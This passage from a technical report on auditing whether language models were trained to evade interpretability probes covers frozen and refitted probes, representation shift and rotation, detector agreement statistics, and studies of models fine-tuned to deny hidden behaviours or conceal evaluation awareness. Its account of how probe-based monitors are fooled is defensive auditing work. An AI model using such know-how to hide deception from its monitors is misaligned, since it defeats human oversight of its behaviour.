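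It's also odd that the fresh probes did worse on this model than the held-out ones, 0.770 against 0.866. A fresh probe at the same layer could in principle learn the same weights as a held-out probe, so the layer should contain enough information for it to reach about 0.866. The shortfall points to a problem with fitting the probes or measuring them. One possible cause is a shortage of toxic examples. If the fresh probes had 500 responses to learn from, as the original probes did, only about 55 would have been toxic, compared with about 115 before training. But this can't fully explain the shortfall, because the two models trained with probes would have supplied only 70 to 75 toxic examples.

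Wehner and Fritz also ran each condition with one random seed and warn that their results are noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so a rate of 11 percent means 11 toxic responses. If they computed AUROC on a sample of that size, the standard error of the 0.770 would be about 0.09, and the gap between it and the one-probe model's 0.926 would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance alone could plausibly produce. Two held-out probes are also too few to show how much such probes normally vary. They may vary a lot in this experiment, because probes fitted on different samples of the same data had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

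The result is still useful to an auditor because it shows that low probe accuracy doesn't prove a model was trained against a probe. In this case, ordinary training lowered accuracy and training on a probe's rankings didn't. One case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens. The numbers also may not carry over to deception probes, because toxicity is easy to see in a model's text and deception often isn't.

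### What adversarial training left behind

Researchers had already compared trained-against and fresh classifiers years earlier, in work on fairness. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted networks that could judge the sentiment of a tweet without encoding the author's race, gender or age. They trained each network together with an adversary, a classifier that tries to read the attribute from the network's internal representation. The adversary learns to lower its own error while the rest of the network minimizes

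L = L_task − λL_adv

so the network benefits when the adversary does badly. It's similar to training against a probe that the developer keeps refitting.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary identified race with 49.0 percent accuracy, no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing on balanced data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same data. It reached 56.0 percent, and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In three other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 57.3 and 63.1 percent, while the adversary remained near 50 percent.

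Stronger adversaries helped somewhat, but no method removed the attributes completely. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Making the adversary larger or giving it more weight helped in some settings but made things worse in others.

A developer therefore can't show that information is gone by pointing to a probe used in training that no longer finds it. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score can't be trusted without an outside check, and an auditor shouldn't trust the developer's own probes without one either.

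The experiment also gives some support to the forensic test. Elazar and Goldberg had trained the same networks without an adversary, and compared with those controls, adversarial training reduced a fresh classifier's accuracy on race from 64.5 to 56.0 percent in the sentiment task and from 71.5 to 63.1 percent in a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. For gender and age the reductions were only 1.6 and 2.1 points. An auditor would expect these drops, but in Wehner and Fritz's preference runs, fresh classifiers did better after training with a probe.

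The training method probably accounts for much of the difference. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small network with gradients from a constantly updated adversary, explicitly to erase the attribute. In a language model, even training against constantly updated probes may not noticeably reduce the accuracy of fresh ones. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fresh probes recovered harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well after such training as before it.

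### What a working fresh probe leaves open

A fresh probe may succeed by reading information that the model does not use, so its success is not enough to conclude that monitoring still works or that any evasion was superficial. Belinkov's review attributes this problem to training the model and the probe separately, on different tasks.

Belinkov describes experiments in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example of a model's original training task, so knowing it couldn't help the model. Probes could still learn to read the property from the model's representations. Other researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. They found that a property probes could read very accurately sometimes mattered little to the model's predictions. But at least some probes do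 find features that a model uses. In an earlier experiment, researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows the same gap in current models. The study tested six open-weight base models on whether statements were true, including statements with a "not" in them. Probes could read the truth of the negated statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, yet several answered as if they couldn't tell. Post-training mostly fixed the answers. An auditor who looked only at probe accuracy would have judged the models equally good before and after post-training, even though their behavior had changed a great deal.

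A fresh probe for deception may detect a lie only after the model has written it. Once the model writes a false sentence, that sentence becomes part of its input for the next token, and a probe that averages over the whole answer may recognize the falsehood from it. Training against a probe could have changed whatever led the model to lie while leaving this later trace intact. The fresh probe would then have an excellent AUROC on finished answers but fail to detect the lie before the model writes it. Comparing the probe's accuracy just before the answer starts with its accuracy over the whole answer would help show whether it detects lies beforehand or only afterward.

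An auditor can also test whether the model uses what the fresh probe detects, by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's lying changes. If it doesn't, the probe may be picking up a by-product of lying, and its high score would then be poor evidence about whether the developer trained against the parts of the model that produce the lie.

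## Measuring how representations moved

When an old probe fails and a newly trained one works, the auditor knows that the old probe's weights no longer fit the model, but not how the activations changed. They may have shifted past the probe's threshold or rotated away from its direction. The auditor can distinguish these changes by measuring them, and they may be evidence of different kinds of training.

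### What to measure

Let *w* be the weights of a probe fitted on the base model and *w′* the weights of a fresh probe on the final model. The angle θ between them satisfies

cos θ = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of *w*. At 0 degrees the probes read the same direction, and at 90 degrees their directions have nothing in common. With thousands of activations per layer, two directions picked at random are almost always within a few degrees of 90.

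Two probes fitted on the same model also differ, so it's easy to read too much into this angle. When Wehner and Fritz fitted probes to the same model on different samples of the same data, the average cosine between them was equivalent to about 76 degrees. The auditor should therefore fit several probes on the base model to see how far apart they are before any training. The line from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one is steadier than a fitted probe. Tsatsos used the equivalent line for harmful requests to measure the rotations of 17 to 35 degrees in ordinary successor models. The angles between probe weights for the distilled models were larger, about 40 to 48 degrees, but some of the difference may come from fitting the probes.

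Both models' activations also need to be in the same units, because a few activations in a language model have enormous values and can dominate a raw cosine. In one model family, Tsatsos got raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, but got stable values after dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Results also depend on where in the text the activations are measured. Laubrock found that old probes kept working on the text a model was judging, but only partly worked at the point where the model was about to answer.

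The second measurement is how far each class has moved along the old probe's direction. Let μ_D and μ_H be the average activations on deceptive and honest texts in the base model, μ_D′ and μ_H′ the averages in the final model, and σ the standard deviation of the old probe's scores within a class. The shifts are

s_D = w · (μ_D′ − μ_D) / σ

s_H = w · (μ_H′ − μ_H) / σ

The distance between the classes, as the old probe sees it, is

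d = w · (μ_D − μ_H) / σ

in the base model. If σ stays the same, this distance changes by s_D − s_H, so it doesn't change at all when both classes move equally. Using *w′* and the final model's averages gives the distance that a fresh probe sees. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance also determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference varies more than either score alone.

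The last measurement, effective rank, describes how many directions the activations really use. One common version is

r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal directions. Ten directions with equal variance give a rank of 10, while one direction with nearly all the variance gives a rank close to 1. A fall in effective rank might expose the kind of training in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which shrank whatever variation the probe couldn't read. It would say little about a model that had merely moved its activations.

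### Why one number isn't enough

Suppose a deception probe gives deceptive texts an average score of +2 and honest texts an average of −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. With the threshold at zero, it catches 98 percent of the deceptive texts. If training then shifts all the scores by −3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the probe catches only 16 percent, but its AUROC is still about 0.998.

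Other changes leave different patterns:

| Change | Average scores, deceptive and honest | Deceptive texts caught | False alarms | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2, −2 | 98% | 2% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Both classes shift by −3 | −1, −5 | 16% | about 0% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classes rotate by 60 degrees | +1, −1 | 84% | 16% | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Classes rotate by 120 degrees | −1, +1 | 16% | 84% | 0.079 | 0.998 |
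| Classes move closer together | +0.5, −0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The shift and the 120-degree rotation have the same effect on the share of deceptive texts caught, and differ only in AUROC and false alarms. Reporting both the share caught and the AUROC also helps the auditor choose a repair, since moving the threshold to −3 fully restores the shifted probe but wouldn't help the rotated one.

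The rotation rows assume that each class forms a round cloud, so the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between the classes. A 30-degree rotation would then leave 87 percent of the distance and lower the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993. Real probes can keep more of the distance than this formula predicts. In the distilled models that Tsatsos tested, the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent, compared with the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes didn't read. Measuring the angle is therefore a poor substitute for running the old probe.

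### Training against frozen and refitted probes

The most detailed measurements of models trained against probes are in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen. They tested whether probe scores could make a model safer when no other training signal did so. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct, which its developer never trained to refuse requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

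The researchers compared four detectors: a single linear probe, a single nonlinear probe, a group of 16 linear probes, and a group of 16 nonlinear probes. A nonlinear probe transforms the activations before scoring them, so it can draw a curved boundary. Each group flagged a token if any of its probes did. They fitted the harmfulness detectors on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from an existing dataset.

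At each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the detector scored every token of the answers at layer 19. For a single probe, each token added

max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss. This pushes the score *z* down until it reaches −1 and then stops. The gradient passed through the probe into the model, while a second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests. The honesty runs were similar, but lasted 30 steps and used probes at 16 layers.

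The main comparison was between three ways of handling the probe during training. A frozen probe never changed. An updated probe was fitted further after every change to the model, starting from the probe's current weights. A retrained probe was fitted from scratch each time. All the refitting used the same labeled answers, run through the current model.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models went on helping with harmful requests. Their score on StrongREJECT, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much usable help a response gives, stayed above 0.40 for every model and detector. With updated probes, it fell much further. The researchers then chose from each run the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95 percent of the original model's performance on general tasks. They tested these checkpoints on 40 new harmful requests and fitted fresh linear probes on them:

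| Detector used in training | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, fresh AUROC | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, fresh AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
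| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The fresh probes' AUROC hardly varies, while harmfulness ranges from 0.01 to 0.76. An auditor who looked only at fresh probes could not have told which models had been trained against a probe, or which of those had become safer. The last three rows may show a slight effect of this training. Fresh probes' AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.04 in all six runs that used 16 nonlinear probes, and never by more than 0.01 in the runs that used a single linear probe. But the test sets had only 250 examples per class, so a single difference of this size could easily be noise.

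These figures support Nanda's guess that a new probe would work on a model trained against a frozen probe. Harmfulness also stayed readable at most layers when the researchers refitted the probe after every step, which is some evidence against the worry that regular refitting would produce representations no probe can read. With retrained probes, though, some later layers did become harder to read, and 50 steps is very few compared with a frontier model's training.

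The researchers also measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. When told to write a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, Qwen3-14B wrote it, while a trained version objected that the premise was false. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after training with a single updated linear probe, to 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with 16 linear ones. Fresh probes scored 0.99 on the original model, 0.98 on the model trained with the single linear probe, and 0.99 on the model trained with the nonlinear probes.

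Those last figures come from examples like the ones used to fit the probes, in which the model had instructions to lie. On MASK, the fresh probes had an AUROC of 0.73 for the original model and 0.72 and 0.69 for the trained ones. An auditor looking for lies told under pressure would therefore start with a weak detector, even if the model hadn't been trained against it.

The safer models almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other responses, especially Mistral's, were broken text. A fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in the recipe, so it was partly detecting the topic rather than the harm.

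The improvement was also fragile. Further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated nonlinear probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the further training overrode a small update. If so, other lightly trained models could be just as fragile, and an auditor might not be able to use fragility to tell whether a model was trained against probes.

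### What moved

Within the first few training steps, the frozen linear probe's average scores for harmful and benign answers fell together. The two classes were still separated, but every harmful answer now scored below the fixed threshold, so the probe flagged none of them. The second row of the worked example shows the same change.

A common shift is probably the easiest way to lower a frozen probe's scores. The loss applied to every answer, so the model could add roughly the same amount to every activation without learning to treat harmful answers differently. Refitting the probe removes this shortcut, because if both classes shift by −3 and the threshold shifts by −3 too, the harmful answers are as far above it as before. The model then has to lower its loss some other way, such as by writing different answers.

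The updated and retrained probes ended up as much as about 90 degrees away from their starting directions, which is also the angle to expect between two unrelated directions. A retrained probe would differ somewhat from the original even if the model had not changed. This is less of a concern for the updated probes because each continued from its previous weights, although the additional fitting could also have turned them a little.

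An auditor might therefore look for a large common shift as a sign of training against a frozen probe, and for a large rotation as a sign of training against a refitted one. The study measured both only for harmfulness, so the results may differ for deception probes. It also trained the model by passing gradients through the probe. If a developer used the probe's score only as a reward, with no direct pressure on the activations, both changes might be much smaller.

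### How specific these signs are

To use either sign as evidence, an auditor needs to know how often it appears in models that weren't trained against probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes suitable controls, which are versions of Mistral and Llama trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of preference training. But the paper doesn't report shift, rotation or fresh-probe AUROC for these models, so the false positive rate of these signs is unknown.

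Existing results suggest that representations also move in models that weren't trained against interpretability tools. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples without any probe signal. Frozen probes kept AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995, but their accuracy at the original threshold was at most 0.60 in 49 of 72 measurements. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that ordinary RL can also rotate a task-related direction while shifting activations more broadly. What a fixed probe can read and what a refitted probe can read may also change separately during normal training, according to *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026).

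The auditor could make a more specific comparison within the same model by measuring the shift along the developer's probe, along held-out deception probes, and along many directions unrelated to deception, much as Tsatsos did with 38 control directions for rotation. If the shift is −3 along the developer's probe and between −0.5 and 0.5 along every unrelated direction, general drift is a poor explanation. The held-out probes would then help rule out the possibility that innocent training changed how the model treats deception.

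The researchers have released their trained checkpoints, so an auditor can test whether the comparison works on models known to have been trained against a probe. The auditor could also train matching DPO models to estimate the false positive rate. But the released checkpoints are easy cases, because the probe provided the only training signal toward better behavior and training lasted only a few dozen steps. If a developer added a weak probe penalty to months of other training, the effect would probably be harder to detect, so a test that caught every released checkpoint could still miss most real breaches.

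### Accuracy below chance

A newly trained probe sometimes does worse than guessing, which seems like a much stranger sign. Rupa and Andy (2026) found this in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* while studying whether models still encode passages they have supposedly forgotten. They repeatedly trained a probe to tell memorized passages from paraphrases, each time leaving out one passage and its paraphrase, and tested the probe on that pair. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the probe had learned nothing general about memorization.

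In three models, they trained against the direction the probe reads. Fresh probes then had accuracies of 0.189 in a small test model, 0.107 in Pythia-70M and 0.417 in Mistral-7B. An auditor who took a low number to mean that the information was gone would clear these models. But a probe far below chance still separates the classes, as Jayabahu's truth probe did with its AUROC of 0.080, so Rupa and Andy recommend reporting

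corrected accuracy = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

which gives 0.811, 0.893 and 0.583 for the three models.

Raw accuracy may be more useful for a forensic test. Rupa and Andy compared ten versions of the small test model, including the original and several treated with other methods of removing memorized text. At the last layer, fresh probes had accuracies of 0.189 to 0.222 on the three versions trained against the probe's direction across the whole network, and at least 0.556 on the other seven. In this small comparison, only those three versions had accuracies far below chance.

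It can also happen without training, however. In a fourth model, GPT-2 Medium, accuracy fell to 0.061 after Rupa and Andy removed directions from its activations while it ran, without changing any weights. Jayabahu's probe also came from a model whose weights had not changed. The samples were also small, with five to nine passages per model. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels on Pythia-70M, the best corrected accuracy across five depths was 0.929 or higher in 5 percent of the shuffles, so the 0.893 is weaker evidence than it looks.

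Leaving out one pair at a time may have produced some of the reversals. Suppose there are three pairs of passages, and along some direction the memorized passage differs from its paraphrase by +1, +1 and −2. The average difference is zero, as it might be after training that pushes the two classes together. If the researcher leaves out the third pair, the other two average +1, so the probe predicts that memorized passages score higher, which is wrong for the third. If the researcher leaves out either of the others, the remaining pairs average −0.5, so the probe predicts that memorized passages score lower, which is wrong for the pair left out. The probe fails every time, although the direction contains no general information about memorization. Rupa and Andy don't test this explanation.

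An auditor could check this by testing the same probe on many new texts. If the reversal came only from leaving out pairs in a small sample, accuracy should return to about 0.5. If it stays far below 0.5, the model still separates the classes, and the auditor would need to find out why the probe learned them the wrong way round. The same result from an old frozen probe would be harder to explain by a simple penalty on its score, because such a penalty rewards lower scores for deceptive texts but not higher scores for honest ones.

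## Comparing detectors that work in different ways

When a deception probe misses most of a model's lies, the auditor can't tell from that alone whether training targeted the probe or the lies became harder to detect in general. Other detectors may help distinguish the two. If training only lowered one probe's score, a detector that uses a different signal should still flag the same lies, but it should miss them too if they are harder to detect in general. A detector that disagrees with the others far more on the audited model than on a clean control is therefore a sign that training targeted it.

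### Choosing the detectors

Two detectors with the same weakness will rarely disagree, so the auditor wants detectors that differ in their training data, their layer and the way they work. Besides linear and nonlinear probes, the candidates include:

- **Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a mix of many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers label the features, and the auditor can watch the ones labeled as deception. The labels can mislead. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used features to undo deliberate underperformance in Llama-3.3-70B. The best one recovered 25 percent of the lost accuracy, and one labeled as Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22 percent.
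- **Tools that put activations into words.** The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation is pushing the model toward, by replacing all later layers with a linear approximation. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer.
- **Behavioral tests.** Another language model can read the transcript and judge whether it contains a lie, or the auditor can ask the model follow-up questions.

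The auditor sets each detector's threshold on a clean control, for instance to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. The auditor then runs all the detectors on the same inputs in the audited model and in several controls. Eight detectors make 28 pairs, and agreement will fall in a few of them by chance. It's safer to choose one comparison in advance, such as the developer's own probe against all the others.

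### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two detectors give the same verdict, but this can be high by chance. In *ASSERT* (2026), two language models judged 120 transcripts for deception. Each called 84 percent of them deceptive, and they gave the same verdict on 100. Two judges who called 84 percent deceptive at random would already agree on about 73 percent of transcripts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

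κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each detector flags an answer. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the two judges it is only about 0.38, although they agreed 83 percent of the time.

Suppose an auditor runs a developer's probe and a text judge on 200 answers from each of three models, and 100 of each model's answers are lies. These counts are invented:

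| | Clean control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the answer | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the probe flags it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the judge flags it | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Neither flags it | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| κ | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.61 |

Model A has the suspicious pattern. The judge flags 90 answers, as it does on the control, but the probe now misses most of them. Model B's κ is close to the control's, but the two detectors together flag only 40 answers, so at least 60 lies go undetected.

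κ depends on the thresholds. The auditor should also compute a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two detectors place the answers. With no ties, Spearman's version is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an answer's two ranks and *n* is the number of answers. If one detector ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then Σd² = 2 and r = 0.8. If training lowered all the probe's scores by the same amount, κ would fall but r would stay the same. If both fall, the probe has started to order the answers differently.

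### Disagreement in ordinary models

Detectors often disagree even on models that nobody trained against them. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four open-weight models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the best detector overall on this benchmark was a language model reading the transcript, while probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions were near chance on most of the datasets.

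The judge failed on one dataset, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it knew. The lie is often "I do not know the answer," which a model also says when it honestly doesn't know. Al Zami and colleagues tested the benchmark's probe recipe on these lies in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes at layers 20 and 40 had the same design and training data but ranked the answers in nearly opposite orders, with AUROCs of 0.109 and 0.936 respectively.

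The layer-40 probe also flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, although it ranked them well. Its κ with a detector that caught the lies would have been around zero or lower. An auditor who looked only at κ could have mistaken a badly placed threshold for evasion.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, produced a result even closer to the suspicious pattern. The researchers fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behavior, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. The training used no lie detector. The researchers then tested four detectors: a judge that read both the reasoning and the answer, a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, a probe that read the model's reply to "did you lie?", and a classifier based on the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions.

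The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. When the original models lied because a prompt told them to, the last three detectors had medians of 0.81 to 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, the instruction probe fell to 0.52, the follow-up probe to 0.65 and the unrelated questions to 0.50, while the judge scored 0.82. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by reading the models' reasoning and had discarded answers whose reasoning didn't clearly show them. Even so, both probes mostly failed while the judge kept working, and training against a probe was not the cause.

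Cooney and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the fine-tuning from the difficulty of the lie. They gave the original models a prompt describing one of the hidden behaviors, knowing the user's gender but denying it. The instruction probe did badly here too, so it probably couldn't detect this kind of lie even before fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened it. This weakening would have looked like a sign of evasion in a comparison with a clean control that had no comparable fine-tuning.

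A probe may also flag nothing because it is weak. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts and found them highly effective in the same setting. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Before drawing conclusions from a detector that flags nothing, the auditor should confirm that the detector catches this kind of lie in a clean control.

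Much of the disagreement between probes comes from what they learned to detect besides deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published linear probes that differed mainly in their training data. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it, so a probe that had learned to detect disobedience instead of deception would label the true answer a lie and the false one honest. Two similar tests checked whether probes were tracking how likely the text was, or what a character in the prompt believed. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

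Probes that track different by-products of lying can give the same result on ordinary lies, where the by-products occur together, but different results when only some of them occur. Jayabahu found a related problem in the secret-bit game, where probes trained to detect a deceptive *instruction* did not consistently score actual lies higher than truthful answers.

### The evaluation-awareness study

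*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to testing the idea behind this method. The researchers trained a model not to mention when it recognized a prompt as a test, then examined whether interpretability tools could still detect that recognition.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited transcripts to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the resulting model added the symbol to 99.7 percent of its answers. But a judge found it remarking on test-like questions in only 17 percent of its reasoning, compared with 34.5 percent for the original model.

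The symbol gave the researchers a label for each prompt. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian Lens, and an Activation Oracle, all built on the original model, and asked how well each could predict the symbol before it appeared. These are AUROCs just before the model began to reason, for two of the probes and for the best version of each other tool:

| Prompts | Probe from labeled prompts | Probe from the model's remarks | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
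|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with test cues) | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

The researchers fitted the first probe on prompts that stated who the model was talking to, such as "You are talking to a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They fitted the second on sentences in which the original model had written that a prompt looked like a test. The BBH scores mean little, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

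On WildChat, the second probe and the Jacobian Lens worked fairly well, while the other two tools, including the Activation Oracle, did little better than guessing. On EvalAwareBench, the Activation Oracle did best and the second probe was at chance. An auditor could have concluded from the WildChat results that the model was trained against the oracle, or from the EvalAwareBench results that it was trained against the second probe, but the training used neither tool.

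The second probe had the best median of the ten, 0.661. The researchers also tried 12 neutral directions unrelated to evaluation, and the highest-scoring one reached a median of about 0.69, so part of the disagreement in the table may be noise. The scores also compare each tool only with the symbol. Two tools that both score 0.5 could give identical verdicts or opposite ones, so computing κ between them would require their scores on each prompt.

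The training had reduced the evidence in the model's own remarks but did not interfere with the internal tools, so comparing detectors should be a good way to catch evasion in this case. But the internal tools were too unreliable to show it consistently.

### Why detectors are less independent than they look

Ten probes that agree may provide little more evidence than one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements that followed them, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance, the layer for 2.7 percent and the statements for 2.5 percent. If agreement follows the same pattern, probes trained with the same instructions at different layers are nearly the same detector.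 But the study compared only three layers, and results from the Liars' Bench probes show that the layer sometimes matters a great deal.

Rebuilding a detector from new training examples may not provide independent evidence if the method stays the same. Al Zami and colleagues built a detector direction by comparing questions a model can answer with questions nobody can answer, then built another the same way from newly written questions. The cosine between the two directions was 0.99, so they warn that the second direction's agreement with the first "is not independent evidence". Agreement between similar language-model judges has the same problem. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four judges to find where AI agents had gone wrong, and concluded that the judges amounted to two lineages with different biases because the two GPT-6 judges mostly agreed with each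 other.

Shared blind spots limit how much a second detector can add. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the lies, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose one misses 10 percent and the other 20 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2 percent of the lies, and the second detector would catch 80 percent of what the first one missed. With ρ = 0.28, both miss 5.4 percent, and the second catches only 46 percent of the first one's misses.

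That value of ρ comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) fitted truth probes on 15 models and used the probes to judge the same claims. A second model's probe exposed only about 40 percent of the better probe's errors. Probes on a single model could share even more errors, since they read the same activations.

Gorbett and colleagues also checked whether the probes made the same mistakes because they had learned from the same examples. Fitting them on separate halves of the data lowered ρ by only 0.043 for one type of probe and didn't lower it for the other. But both halves came from the same datasets, so a misleading cue that ran through a whole dataset would still have affected both probes. An auditor who wants independent detectors probably needs to train them on data from different sources.

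Combining a probe with a text reader looks more promising. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a system that used a probe for clear cases and passed about 8 percent of inputs to a language model made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone. The error bars were wide, but the result suggests that the two fail on partly different inputs.

### Why agreement doesn't clear a model

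Detectors can agree because they miss the same lies, as with Model B in the invented table. In published work, evasion has carried over to detectors that the developer never used in training. If that happens, agreement could stay high, or even rise, as the detectors get worse.

The auditor therefore needs answers already known to be lies, and has to report how many of them each detector catches. Such answers are hard to identify without relying on another detector. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), several language models judged 600 responses for deception, and the two strongest agreed with each other at κ = 0.80. The paper warns that "Agreement between judges is not accuracy", because nobody had established which responses were really deceptive.

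Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way around this for probes that judge whether claims are true. The auditor gives two probes both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both probes accept both claims, they share an error, and the auditor can count such cases without knowing the answers. But on three of the four datasets they tested, this method revealed only 5 to 39 percent of the errors that pairs of probes shared. In many of the other shared errors, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which an auditor who doesn't know the answers can't distinguish from both probes being right.

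## Looking for traces in the weights and in differences between checkpoints

Probes and other detectors need examples labeled as lies. An auditor with checkpoints from before and after a stage of training can start without labeled examples, by comparing the two checkpoints and asking what kind of training would explain the difference. Researchers developed most of these comparison methods to recover what a model was fine-tuned on, not to detect a probe's influence on training, so the auditor also has to judge how well the results apply to this problem.

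### What the earlier checkpoint adds

Work on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, shows how much an earlier checkpoint can help. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled small language models from three known teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates.

The obvious method is to see which teacher's answers the student finds most probable. This picked the right teacher for 29 percent of the students taught by Llama-3.3-70B and for none of the others, probably because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the student with a reference model, such as an earlier checkpoint from the same family:

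f = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ_S(y) is the student's average loss per token on a teacher's answer *y*, and ℓ_R(y) is the reference model's. With this score, they identified the teacher of all 19 students they tested.

Suppose a student's loss on teacher A's answers was 0.7 at an earlier checkpoint and is 0.6 now, while its loss on teacher B's answers fell from 1.5 to 0.9. B is more likely to be the teacher because training lowered the loss by 0.6 on B's answers and by only 0.1 on A's, even though the student's current loss is lower on A's.

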